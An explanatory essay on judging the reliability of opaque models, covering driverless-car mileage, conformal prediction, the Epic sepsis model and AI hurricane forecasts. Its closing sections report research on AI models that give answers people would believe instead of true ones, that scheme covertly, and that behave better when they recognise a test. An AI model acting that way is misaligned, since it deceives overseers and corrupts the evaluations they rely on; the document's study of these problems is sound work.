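Engineers have also tried having separate teams write several versions of a program and using the majority answer. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. If the combined system runs once a second for an hour, its probability of failing is about 1 in 100 million. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, that probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

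The evidence suggests that different versions of a program do not fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so the other versions are more likely to fail on it too. A hospital that checks one neural network against another should expect the same problem, especially if both were trained on the same records.

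Combining all this evidence raises confidence, but not enough, according to Littlewood and Strigini. They recommend keeping safety-critical functions simple and separate, changing proven designs gradually, and designing the surrounding system so that no piece of software has to be ultra-reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, assessors were never to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, so a plant that needed more safety had to get it from separate mechanisms. Johnson and Butler add in *Design for Validation* that formal proof is practical only for systems designed with proof in mind.

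Butler and Finelli are more pessimistic. They see a choice between accepting less reliability and giving up on measuring it, and like neither. The official guidance for airliner software took the second course and set no numerical failure rate for software errors, because its drafters had found no way of estimating one that they could trust enough. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

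Both 1993 papers are about programs that people wrote line by line. The reliability of deep neural networks is harder to assess because most of the evidence that could supplement testing is missing. Nobody designed their internal steps, there is no well-tested theory of where they fail, and it is unclear what exact specification a proof would use for a task such as "recognise a pedestrian". Opacity is therefore a disadvantage even to someone who cares only about reliability, because it leaves little evidence besides testing, which is weakest where failures must be extremely rare. This is a much smaller problem for the chest-pain model, which needs 1,500 clean follow-ups rather than a billion hours.

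### Driverless cars

Driving is an intermediate case. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died in crashes, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the formula for a clean record to this rate. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's fleet, which later became Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles.

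It is also unrealistic to expect a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if driverless cars caused 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, it would take 11 billion miles of driving to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same fleet would need about 500 years to drive that far. Detecting a 20% reduction in reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, would take 161 million miles. They concluded that developers can't establish the cars' safety by test driving alone before selling them.

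The mileage has grown quickly since then. Waymo reported on 24 September 2026 that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, they were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or worse. Earlier estimates of the reduction in serious crashes were also large. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* gives 85% from a peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles, and a later update from Waymo gives 92%.

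The absolute numbers are small but large enough to support a conclusion. From data covering 220.6 million miles up to March 2026, Waymo calculates that its cars avoided 47 serious crashes, a reduction of 94%. That implies about 50 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. A rate estimated from three crashes is imprecise, and the true average for that distance could be nearly 9. Even then, the reduction would be more than 80% if the benchmark for human drivers is right.

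The benchmark is open to some doubt. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but can't fully adjust for the time of day, which could make its cars look safer than they are. It also doesn't correct for serious crashes that human drivers fail to report, but that probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo does the comparison itself, but it uses crash reports that it must legally file with a federal agency and that outside researchers can check. Only a very large error in the benchmark could explain a difference of this size.

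At the average American rate, people driving 270 million miles would cause about three deaths. If Waymo's cars had been involved in none over that distance, the record would be almost exactly long enough to rule out a fatality rate above the human average, but far too short to show a modest improvement. With one death, ruling out a rate above the human average would take about 435 million miles. Waymo's announcement gives no separate figure for deaths, because its "serious injury or worse" category combines them with incapacitating injuries.

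The comparison with 1.09 is also rather loose, because that figure covers every kind of road and vehicle, including country highways and motorcycles. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, and Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways. If human drivers kill fewer people per mile on those city streets, Waymo would need more miles to show that it does no worse.

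There is still indirect evidence that the cars save lives. Up to March, they had 11 intersection crashes with another vehicle in which an airbag inflated, about 95% fewer than the benchmark of 206, and 27% of fatal crashes happen at intersections, according to eWeek. It is hard to believe that such a large reduction in violent crashes has no effect on deaths. However, the reduction varies greatly by type of crash, and was only 48% for rear-end crashes that caused injuries. Applying the 95% figure to deaths would require knowing which kinds of crash would have killed people.

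Waymo has begun driving the Hyundai Ioniq 5 autonomously, using its sixth-generation system and with a specialist on board. Miles that other cars drove with older software are good evidence about the new car and system only if the changes haven't made anything worse.

### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

Predictive accuracy counts every error equally, so it reveals little about the most serious ones, just as a regulator could learn little about deaths from a crash count that included every scratched bumper. Suppose two models each assess 10,000 patients with chest pain, 100 of whom are having a heart attack. As before, an unnecessary night in hospital counts as one unit of harm and a missed heart attack as 500.

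| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks missed | 0 | 50 |
| Healthy patients kept in | 50 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Total harm | 50 | 25,000 |

Both models are right about 9,950 patients, but Model B makes all its errors on patients who are in danger and does 500 times as much harm. About 1 in 200 of its "safe" verdicts is wrong, well above the hospital's limit of 1 in 501. The accuracy figures alone give no reason to prefer either model.

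Testers can weight a model's errors by harm and test the dangerous cases separately without understanding how the model works. But the weights have to come from people, since no test result can determine how many unnecessary nights in hospital are as bad as one missed heart attack.

### Conformal prediction

The hospital may also want to know how uncertain the model's prediction is for a particular patient. A network's own probabilities are a poor guide if they are badly calibrated. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on their calibration and works for any model, however opaque.

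The method produces a set of possible answers instead of a single one. Write *X* for a patient's record, *Y* for her true diagnosis, and *C*(*X*) for the set. The hospital chooses an acceptable error rate α, and the guarantee is

P(*Y* in *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − α

With α at 10%, the set contains the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time.

To build the sets, the hospital takes, say, 999 past patients whose diagnoses it knows and whose records the developer did not use in training. It gives each patient a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true diagnosis. The hospital sorts the scores from lowest to highest and notes the 900th. Suppose it is 0.85. A new patient's set then includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%, because those diagnoses score 0.85 or less. If the model gives acid reflux 70%, a heart attack 20% and a strained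 muscle 10%, the set is "acid reflux or heart attack".

The proof is short. The new patient's true diagnosis also has a score, although nobody knows it yet. If she is like the other 999, her score is equally likely to occupy any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. So there is a 90% chance that it is among the lowest 900, and in that case the set contains her true diagnosis. (Tied scores can only help.)

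"Like the other 999" means that the patients, including the new one, are exchangeable, so every order in which they might have arrived is equally probable. This assumption is slightly weaker than independence but still substantial. It fails if the population changes between the test and tonight, which is one form of distribution shift.

Even a bad model satisfies the guarantee, by producing large sets. A set such as "heart attack, reflux, strain or anxiety" may include the correct diagnosis but be of no use to a doctor.

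The more serious limitation is that the guarantee holds on average over patients, not for each one. If a tenth of the hospital's patients have diabetes, the method could meet a 90% guarantee even if its sets missed the true diagnosis for every diabetic patient, as long as they included it for everyone else. A doctor would then be wrong to tell a diabetic patient that the answer is 90% certain to be in her set.

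The hospital can fix this for any group it has thought of by setting a separate threshold using past patients in that group. It can do the same for a diagnosis. If it sets the threshold using only patients who had heart attacks, it can guarantee that the set will include "heart attack" for at least 99.9% of such patients. But it needs at least 999 past heart attacks to do so, because with fewer, it can meet the guarantee only by putting "heart attack" in every set.

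That is only a third of the 2,995 clean trials needed to exclude a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, because the conformal guarantee is a weaker claim. It holds on average over the samples of past patients the hospital might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can give a threshold that misses more than 1 in 1,000. The 95% bound is meant to make such bad luck rare.

Statisticians have proved that when records contain continuous measurements, such as blood pressure, no method can guarantee that its prediction sets will contain the correct answer 90% of the time for each possible record, unless it makes assumptions about the population or produces sets too large to be useful.

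### Leaving uncertain cases to people

A hospital can let the model decide only the clear cases and send the rest to a cardiologist, which computer scientists call abstention. For instance, it could refer every case where the conformal set contains more than one answer.

Suppose the model is wrong about 500 of 10,000 patients, and 400 of those errors are among the 1,000 patients for whom its confidence is lowest. If it abstains on these, it makes 100 errors on the remaining 9,000, and its accuracy rises from 95% to 98.9%. Whether patients benefit depends on the cardiologist. The total falls to 300 errors if she is right about 80% of the 1,000 difficult cases, but rises to 550 if she is right about only 55%, which is worse than letting the model decide every case. Cases that are hard for the model may well be hard for her too, as with Littlewood and Strigini's programs.

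Letting a model abstain when its confidence is low also doesn't prevent confident errors. If a car's software classifies the moon as a traffic light with near certainty, it won't abstain.

Relying on a model only when it gives a single answer can weaken a conformal guarantee, which promises that the model's set of possible answers will include the right one at a chosen rate across all cases. Suppose a hospital's model chooses between "heart attack" and "no heart attack", and half the patients get a set containing both. Those sets can't be wrong, so all the errors are in the single-answer sets. A method that is right 90% of the time overall may then be right only 80% of the time when it gives a single answer. The hospital therefore has to measure the error rate again on just those cases.

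How often a model should abstain depends on what happens when it does. If a risk score gives no answer, the defendant still gets an ordinary hearing before a judge. In a car at full speed, there is no time to consult anyone, though the car may be able to slow down. In the hospital, suppose a cardiologist's review does a fifth as much harm as an unnecessary night, and the cardiologist is always right. If *p* is the patient's chance of a heart attack, the expected harm, measured in unnecessary nights, is 500*p* from sending the patient home and 1 − *p* from keeping the patient in. A review is better than either when both exceed 0.2, so the model should abstain whenever *p* is between 1 in 2,500 and 80%.

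This is a very wide range, and it may include most of the patients who arrive with chest pain. It also depends on the true risk being below 1 in 2,500 when the model's estimate is. To confirm this at 95% confidence, the hospital would have to send about 7,500 such patients home and find that none of them had a heart attack.

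## Why an accurate model can fail on new cases

The calculations about test records depended on premise 2, that tonight's patient is like the patients in the test. This premise can be false even for a model with an excellent record. The model may have learned to rely on a feature of the test data that doesn't predict outcomes elsewhere. A new hospital may have different patients or routines. Once doctors act on the predictions, they can also change the outcomes the model was supposed to predict.

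### X-ray models that recognised where an image came from

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups trained neural networks to detect the disease on chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what the networks had learned.

The groups had taken their COVID-19 images from one source and their images of healthy or otherwise ill patients from another. DeGrave and colleagues copied this arrangement. Their positive images came from a public collection of 408 X-rays, gathered from scientific papers and websites, and their negative images from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. In such data, any consistent difference between the two sources predicts the diagnosis perfectly, even if it has nothing to do with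 lungs. Computer scientists call such a feature a shortcut, because it predicts the right answer in the test data for a reason that doesn't hold elsewhere.

The networks did very well on new images from the same two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. On the measure used, which Wu and Zhang also used for their photographs of faces, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. If performance means the margin over guessing, a network that scored 0.98 on familiar sources would score about 0.74 on the Valencia X-rays.

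DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the Spanish images and tested them on the original ones. They expected these networks to do better because the images came from one region and one research team had published them, but the scores again fell sharply. The same happened with simpler models and with networks tested only on positive images in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. The second result makes it unlikely that the Spanish cases were just harder to see.

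The researchers used saliency maps to find the shortcuts. These maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the small letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The style of these letters differed between the sources.

To test this, the researchers swapped the letters in one pair of images, between a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the healthy patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the sick one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the sick patient's odds as much as the letters did, and only four raised the healthy patient's odds as much. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image multiplied the predicted odds by about 700.

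Testing a model at another hospital reveals many shortcuts but misses those that hold in both places. Networks can detect a patient's sex from a chest X-ray at any hospital. If men made up more of the COVID-19 patients in both collections, a network could gain accuracy in both by identifying men. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in how patients were positioned also carried over from one dataset to the other. They concluded that signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance, and that hospitals should not use such models until someone has examined what the models rely on.

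That conclusion is reasonable for these networks, though the decisive evidence came from changing the inputs and watching the outputs, which anyone can do with an opaque model. But it is hard to know what to change. Nobody would have swapped the letters without first suspecting that they affected the outputs, and the researchers suspected this because of the saliency maps.

Better data can prevent some of this. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images in four COVID-19 datasets. It found both differences in a public dataset that computer scientists had assembled, and neither in the three that medical professionals had curated. Those three may still contain other shortcuts, since many are possible and the search covered only two. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of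 Chest Radiographs* cites a review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable imaging models, and names shortcuts as a major reason.

### Many models with the same test score

Shortcuts are one example of a more general problem. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could produce many different models that do equally well on the test data. The test score then gives no reason to prefer one of these models, even though they may behave very differently in use.

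Suppose a hospital tests two models on 1,000 patients with chest pain, of whom 100 are having heart attacks. Model A relies on the electrical tracing of the heart. Model B relies on whether the doctor ordered a particular blood test, which doctors at this hospital order only if they suspect a heart attack. Each model classifies 950 patients correctly. A second hospital has the same mix of patients but orders the blood test for everyone with chest pain. Of 1,000 such patients there, Model B flags all of them as having heart attacks and classifies only 100 correctly.

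| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (heart tracing) | 95% | 95% |
| Model B (blood test ordered) | 95% | 10% |

Testing more patients at the first hospital wouldn't help, because even after 100,000 patients the two models' accuracy figures would be more precise but still equal. The hospital would learn more from a few dozen patients for whom the models disagree, such as those with a normal tracing whose doctor ordered the test anyway.

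If the models are interpretable, a doctor can see that B depends on the blood test and ask how other hospitals use it. With a neural network, the developer may not know which kind of model they have. Training usually starts from random numbers, and two runs on the same data with different starting numbers can produce different models. One might depend mostly on the tracing and the other mostly on the order, even if their test scores are the same.

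A developer can train ten networks from different starting numbers and run them all on patients from the new hospital. If the networks disagree much more there than on the original test, at least some of them depend on something that differs at the new hospital. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all ten may have learned the same shortcut. That would be quite likely with the X-rays, since the letters were such an easy clue.

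### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model was a form of logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of facts about the patient into a probability. It was therefore opaque mainly because it was proprietary, like COMPAS.

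Epic and the University of Colorado's health system reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 for Epic's sepsis prediction model, on the same scale as the X-ray networks, according to Habib (2021). In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found a score of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised alerts for 6,971 patients. Only 12% of those alerts were correct.

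The model classified about 80% of the stays correctly, while a model that never raised an alert would have been correct for about 93%. The comparison with doctors is more damaging, because an alert is most useful for patients who have not received antibiotics in time, and the model identified only 183 such patients among the 2,552 with sepsis.

The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures arose partly from how sepsis was defined and timed, not only from differences between patients. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who led the study, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored scores that came after a doctor had acted. Singh said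 that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

This is still distribution shift, meaning a difference between the cases a model was tested on and the cases it is used on. Epic's test included patients whose doctors had already recognised the sepsis, although a warning system is meant for patients whose doctors haven't yet recognised it. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, much as Model B used its blood test, so it could score well partly by detecting that a doctor was already worried.

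The model's scores also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that outside tests of this first version gave scores from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, so it is harder to follow than the first, and each hospital can adjust it using its own past patients. Epic also revised the model in response to criticisms of its inputs and its definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 from Epic's own tests. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients.

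The results for each health system, with the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, were these:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Score (0.5 = guessing) | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed, out of 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients flagged correctly | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The threshold varies widely between hospitals. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 but had patients more like Michigan's would miss far more than 40% of its sepsis cases. The base rate matters too. MetroHealth has the best score, but because sepsis is much rarer there than in Oregon, a smaller share of its flagged patients have sepsis.

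The newer, more complicated model is clearly better than the older, simpler one and has held up outside the company, which counts against the idea that simple models are always safer. But the evidence comes from hospitals that had each adjusted the model to their own patients, and Wong and colleagues advise any hospital that adopts it to test it locally. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who will develop sepsis within 12 hours. At Michigan, the researchers left 30% of patients with sepsis out of the accuracy figures because the model had no usable score for them. These patients fell ill within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet.

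More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

### When acting on a prediction makes it come true

The 2026 study used doctors' orders for cultures and antibiotics to decide who counted as having a suspected infection. An alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, so it could make its own prediction more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, because the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change when the new model arrived and all four systems had already been using alerts from the old one.

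Acting on an accurate model's predictions could be fatal. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because the treatment has unpleasant side effects. It builds a model that predicts from a tumour's growth rate whether the patient will live another six months, and it reserves radiotherapy for those with the best chances. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped, and they die even sooner, as the model predicted.

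An invented example shows how treatment changes the model's accuracy. Suppose the model flags 100 patients as likely to die and clears another 100, of whom 20 die. If the hospital doesn't treat the flagged patients, 80 of them die, and the model is right about 80% of all 200 patients. If it treats them, 50 die and accuracy falls to 65%. If it responds to the flag with extra care, 20 die and accuracy falls to 50%.

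| | All treated as before | Flagged patients untreated | Flagged patients given extra care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100 flagged | 50 | 80 | 20 |
| Deaths among 100 others | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Correct predictions | 130 | 160 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 65% | 80% | 50% |
| Total deaths | 70 | 100 | 40 |

One hospital withholds treatment, which leads to 30 more deaths and raises the model's accuracy from 65% to 80%. Another provides extra care, which saves 30 people but makes the model no more accurate than a coin toss. An administrator who looked only at accuracy would keep the model in the first hospital and withdraw it from the second.

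Checking calibration gives a better warning. A model trained on the original records gives flagged patients a 50% chance of dying, but 80% of them die after the hospital withdraws treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on past patients stays calibrated in use only if the hospital's decisions don't change or the changes make no difference to patients. A model that helps patients must therefore lose its calibration too. In this example, the direction of the error also shows that the change was harmful, because more flagged patients die than the model predicted.

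However, a common response to poor calibration is to retrain the model on recent patients. The retrained model would predict an 80% chance of death for flagged patients. It would be well calibrated again, so poor calibration would no longer serve as a warning, and doctors would seem to have an even stronger reason to withhold treatment.

Juan Perdomo and co-authors studied this kind of loop in 2020. They called it "performative prediction", a term that covers any prediction that influences the outcome it is about, and asked when a model that is repeatedly retrained on the results of its own use will stop changing. In the example, the model stops changing after one round because the outcomes in each new group of untreated patients match the 80% figure, but this stability doesn't mean that the patients are doing well.

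Predictions can also prevent the outcomes they predict. *Performative paternalism* discusses pandemic models, which might forecast that hospitals will run out of intensive-care beds. If people stay at home because of the forecast, the beds don't run out and the forecast looks wrong.

When doctors predict a poor outcome for a patient in a coma and withdraw life support because of it, the patient dies, so the prediction looks correct and nobody can find out whether the patient would have woken up (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021, *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*). *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital refuses the machine to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, the hospital will never learn from its records that a better machine would now save some of those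 patients. The pneumonia model's low scores for asthmatics also reflected past care.

It is unclear how often accurate models do this sort of harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues used no patient data. Their proofs cover a simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. In their simulations, harmful models could gain more than 0.1 in accuracy on the usual 0.5-to-1 scale without any extreme assumptions about the treatment. These results show that good accuracy in use doesn't rule out harm.

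They recommend a trial that randomly gives the model to some doctors and compares how patients fare with and without it. The model can be completely opaque, because researchers compare deaths rather than predictions. London asked for this kind of trial, and neither sepsis study was one.

### Hurricane forecasts

Opaque models have done much better at forecasting hurricanes. A conventional weather model uses the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will develop. An AI weather model is a neural network trained on past weather records, without being given the equations. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that such models find patterns too subtle for a person to extract.

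In 2025, Google DeepMind's model predicted the paths of Atlantic storms with smaller errors than the other leading models or the Hurricane Center's official forecast. ClickOrlando's *the future of forecasting ai emerges as top hurricane model in 2025* (2026) reports that the Center's review also named it the top performer on storm tracks. It wasn't an easy season. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) counts 13 tropical storms, five of which became hurricanes. Three of those reached Category 5, the highest category, and only 2005 had more.

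Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that the model was again ahead of all other public models and the official track forecast, this time in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, based on Franklin's data for 2026 up to 10 September. This result is provisional because the season lasts until the end of November.

A hurricane model's accuracy in predicting a storm's track doesn't show that it can predict the storm's intensity. According to CIRA, a weather research institute at Colorado State University, the official Atlantic track forecasts for 2025 were better than the average of the previous five years, but the intensity forecasts were less accurate because several storms strengthened very quickly. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range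 Weather Forecasts beat the Centre's respected physical model on storm tracks but had essentially no skill at predicting intensity.

Two good seasons are also less evidence than they seem. The Hurricane Center issues many forecasts for each storm, but forecasts for the same storm tend to go wrong together, so the number of storms matters more than the number of forecasts. If a model went through all 13 Atlantic storms of 2025 without a disastrous error, the formula for a clean record would rule out only failure rates above about 21% per storm, assuming the storms are independent.

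Researchers can enlarge the sample by testing models on past storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compares three leading AI models on 178 tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons. The operational versions improved on the European Centre's physics-based forecasts in several respects, and by a larger proportion near cyclones than globally. This is encouraging because it means their good average scores don't come only from calm weather.

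AI weather models still have trouble with rare storms. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) tested Pangu-Weather, an AI model from China, on typhoons from 2020 to 2024. It predicted tracks better than physical models overall, but did badly on the few typhoons that suddenly changed direction, such as Khanun in 2023. Because these typhoons are rare, errors on them barely affect the average, but people on the coast need good forecasts for them at least as much as for ordinary ones.

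The hardest cases are storms stronger than any in a model's training data. Meteorologists call these "gray swans", meaning they are physically possible but so rare that the records don't contain them. In 2025, Qiang Sun and co-authors examined whether AI models can predict such cyclones. In 2026, Zhongwei Zhang and co-authors found that physical models did better than AI models on record-breaking weather more generally. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* describes both teams' results as substantial shortcomings, which raise the concern that AI models succeed only in conditions that are well represented in their training data. Its own results are more favourable, but good forecasts for 178 actual cyclones don't show how well a model would predict one stronger than any on record.

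A physical weather model has an advantage over a neural network in predicting extreme storms, because the same laws of motion and heat apply to weak storms and record-breaking ones. Its approximations may become less accurate in extreme conditions, but forecasters know what those approximations are. They can find out how a neural network handles extreme storms only by testing it on examples, which may not exist.

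Despite this gap, forecasters have good reasons to give the AI models a lot of weight. Throughout the season, they find out within days whether each forecast was right, so they would soon notice if a model started to fail. The forecast also doesn't affect the storm. Even if a million people leave Florida because of a predicted landfall, the hurricane's path is still a fair test of the prediction. A prediction that a coma patient won't recover is harder to test, because if doctors withdraw life support in response, the patient may die even if the prediction was wrong.

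The physical models provide a further check. FOX 5 Atlanta's *National Hurricane Center utilizes AI for storm tracking* reports that the Center planned to keep using DeepMind's model alongside them in 2026. If the AI model predicts that a storm will head out to sea and the physical models predict that it will head towards Miami, the forecaster knows that something needs attention before anyone is hurt. All the models may be wrong together, but a neural network and a program that solves equations are less likely to make the same mistake than two neural networks are. Although the AI model has the strongest record of any opaque model discussed so far, forecasters still compare it with models they understand better, so the Center doesn't rely on it in the strict sense of acting on its output unchecked.

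A hospital can recreate some of these conditions by running a new model silently for a few months. The model scores every patient, but doctors don't see the scores, so the hospital can compare the predictions with outcomes the model didn't influence. Once the hospital switches on the alerts, the model can affect treatment and therefore the outcomes. In a court, even a silent trial wouldn't show what jailed defendants would have done if released.

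## When a model can tell a test from real use

A silent trial is a fair test of the chest-pain model because the model gives a patient the same score whether or not a doctor will see it. Some systems behave differently when they are tested. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests. The cars kept within the limits in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Passing more laboratory tests would not have been better evidence of low emissions on the road, because the software would have detected those tests too.

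Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Developers test how these models behave before releasing them, so the evidence about a model's safety consists largely of its answers and actions in those tests. If the model acts differently in real use, premise 2 is false, because the next case differs from the test cases in a way that affects the model's behaviour.

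Even a model that can't recognise tests may give misleading answers about safety if people can check only the easy ones.

### What the model knows and what a human would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains this problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. A computer operates the vault's machinery in ways too complicated for people to follow, but people can watch the room through a camera. Developers train a neural network, the predictor, to forecast what the camera will show if the vault carries out a given sequence of actions. The system then searches for a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people, and carries it out.

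The video could look good even though the diamond is gone, because some sequences might end with a fake on the pedestal or a camera that no longer shows the room. An accurate predictor would forecast the reassuring video correctly, so these cases wouldn't lower its measured accuracy.

Christiano and colleagues point out that to predict what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must in some form represent the fact that someone will tamper with it. They call this latent knowledge, meaning information the network uses in its calculations but doesn't include in its output. More cameras might help for a while, but sufficiently sophisticated plans could defeat those too. Christiano and colleagues don't want people to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

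The obvious remedy is to ask the model, so developers add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Nobody could supply the right answers for cases of invisible tampering, so developers train the reporter on easy cases, where a weaker system runs the vault and people can see everything that happens. They hope its answers will still be true when people can't check them.

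Training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and answers "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The *human simulator* answers with what a person would believe after watching the predicted video. In the easy cases the person would be right, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same training score.

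To illustrate what happens outside the easy cases, suppose the system considers a million sequences of actions. In 250, the diamond stays safe. In 1,000, it disappears but the video looks perfect, and in the rest, anyone can see that it is gone. People grade each reporter's answers by watching the videos.

| | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| Score according to the human markers | 100% | 99.9% |
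| True accuracy | 99.9% | 100% |
| Share of its "safe" answers that are true | 20% | 100% |

The markers count 1,000 of the translator's correct answers as mistakes. Christiano and colleagues observe that training favours the simulator as soon as the people who supply the answers make any errors. The simulator is wrong about only one plan in a thousand, but the vault carries out only plans that look safe, and four out of five of those lose the diamond. The same base-rate problem arose with the faulty components.

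If a hospital scored a model against its cardiologists' opinions instead of what happened to the patients, a model that predicted those opinions perfectly would be scored as correct on every heart attack the cardiologists missed.

The hospital can at least find out later who had a heart attack. It could also tell the model that relied on heart tracings from the one that relied on blood-test orders by studying patients on whom they disagreed. The two reporters, however, disagree only on questions whose answers people can't check, so accuracy on checkable questions can't show developers which reporter they have.

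Another idea for favouring the translator is to reward a reporter whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, because the simulator's answers depend only on what a viewer would see. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the internal state as a random number to pick one of the situations consistent with the video. Its answers would then vary as required but would be no more truthful.

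Christiano and colleagues' argument shows that a perfect record on questions people can check doesn't guarantee that a reporter will answer other questions truthfully, but it doesn't show that training usually produces human simulators. They deliberately look for worst cases, and reject a method if they can describe one plausible way for it to fail. They also find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones truthfully, since translating what the predictor has already worked out may be the most natural way to answer.

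### Measuring evaluation awareness

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it "evaluation awareness". It complicated a large 2025 study by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, or covertly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. The two organisations trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. OpenAI reported that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

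The fall from 13% to 0.4% is roughly a thirtyfold improvement, but it was measured only in tests. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) warns that the models' growing ability to recognise the tests complicates the results. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the researchers showed that recognising a test caused the models to scheme less. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests, and the two figures don't show how much.

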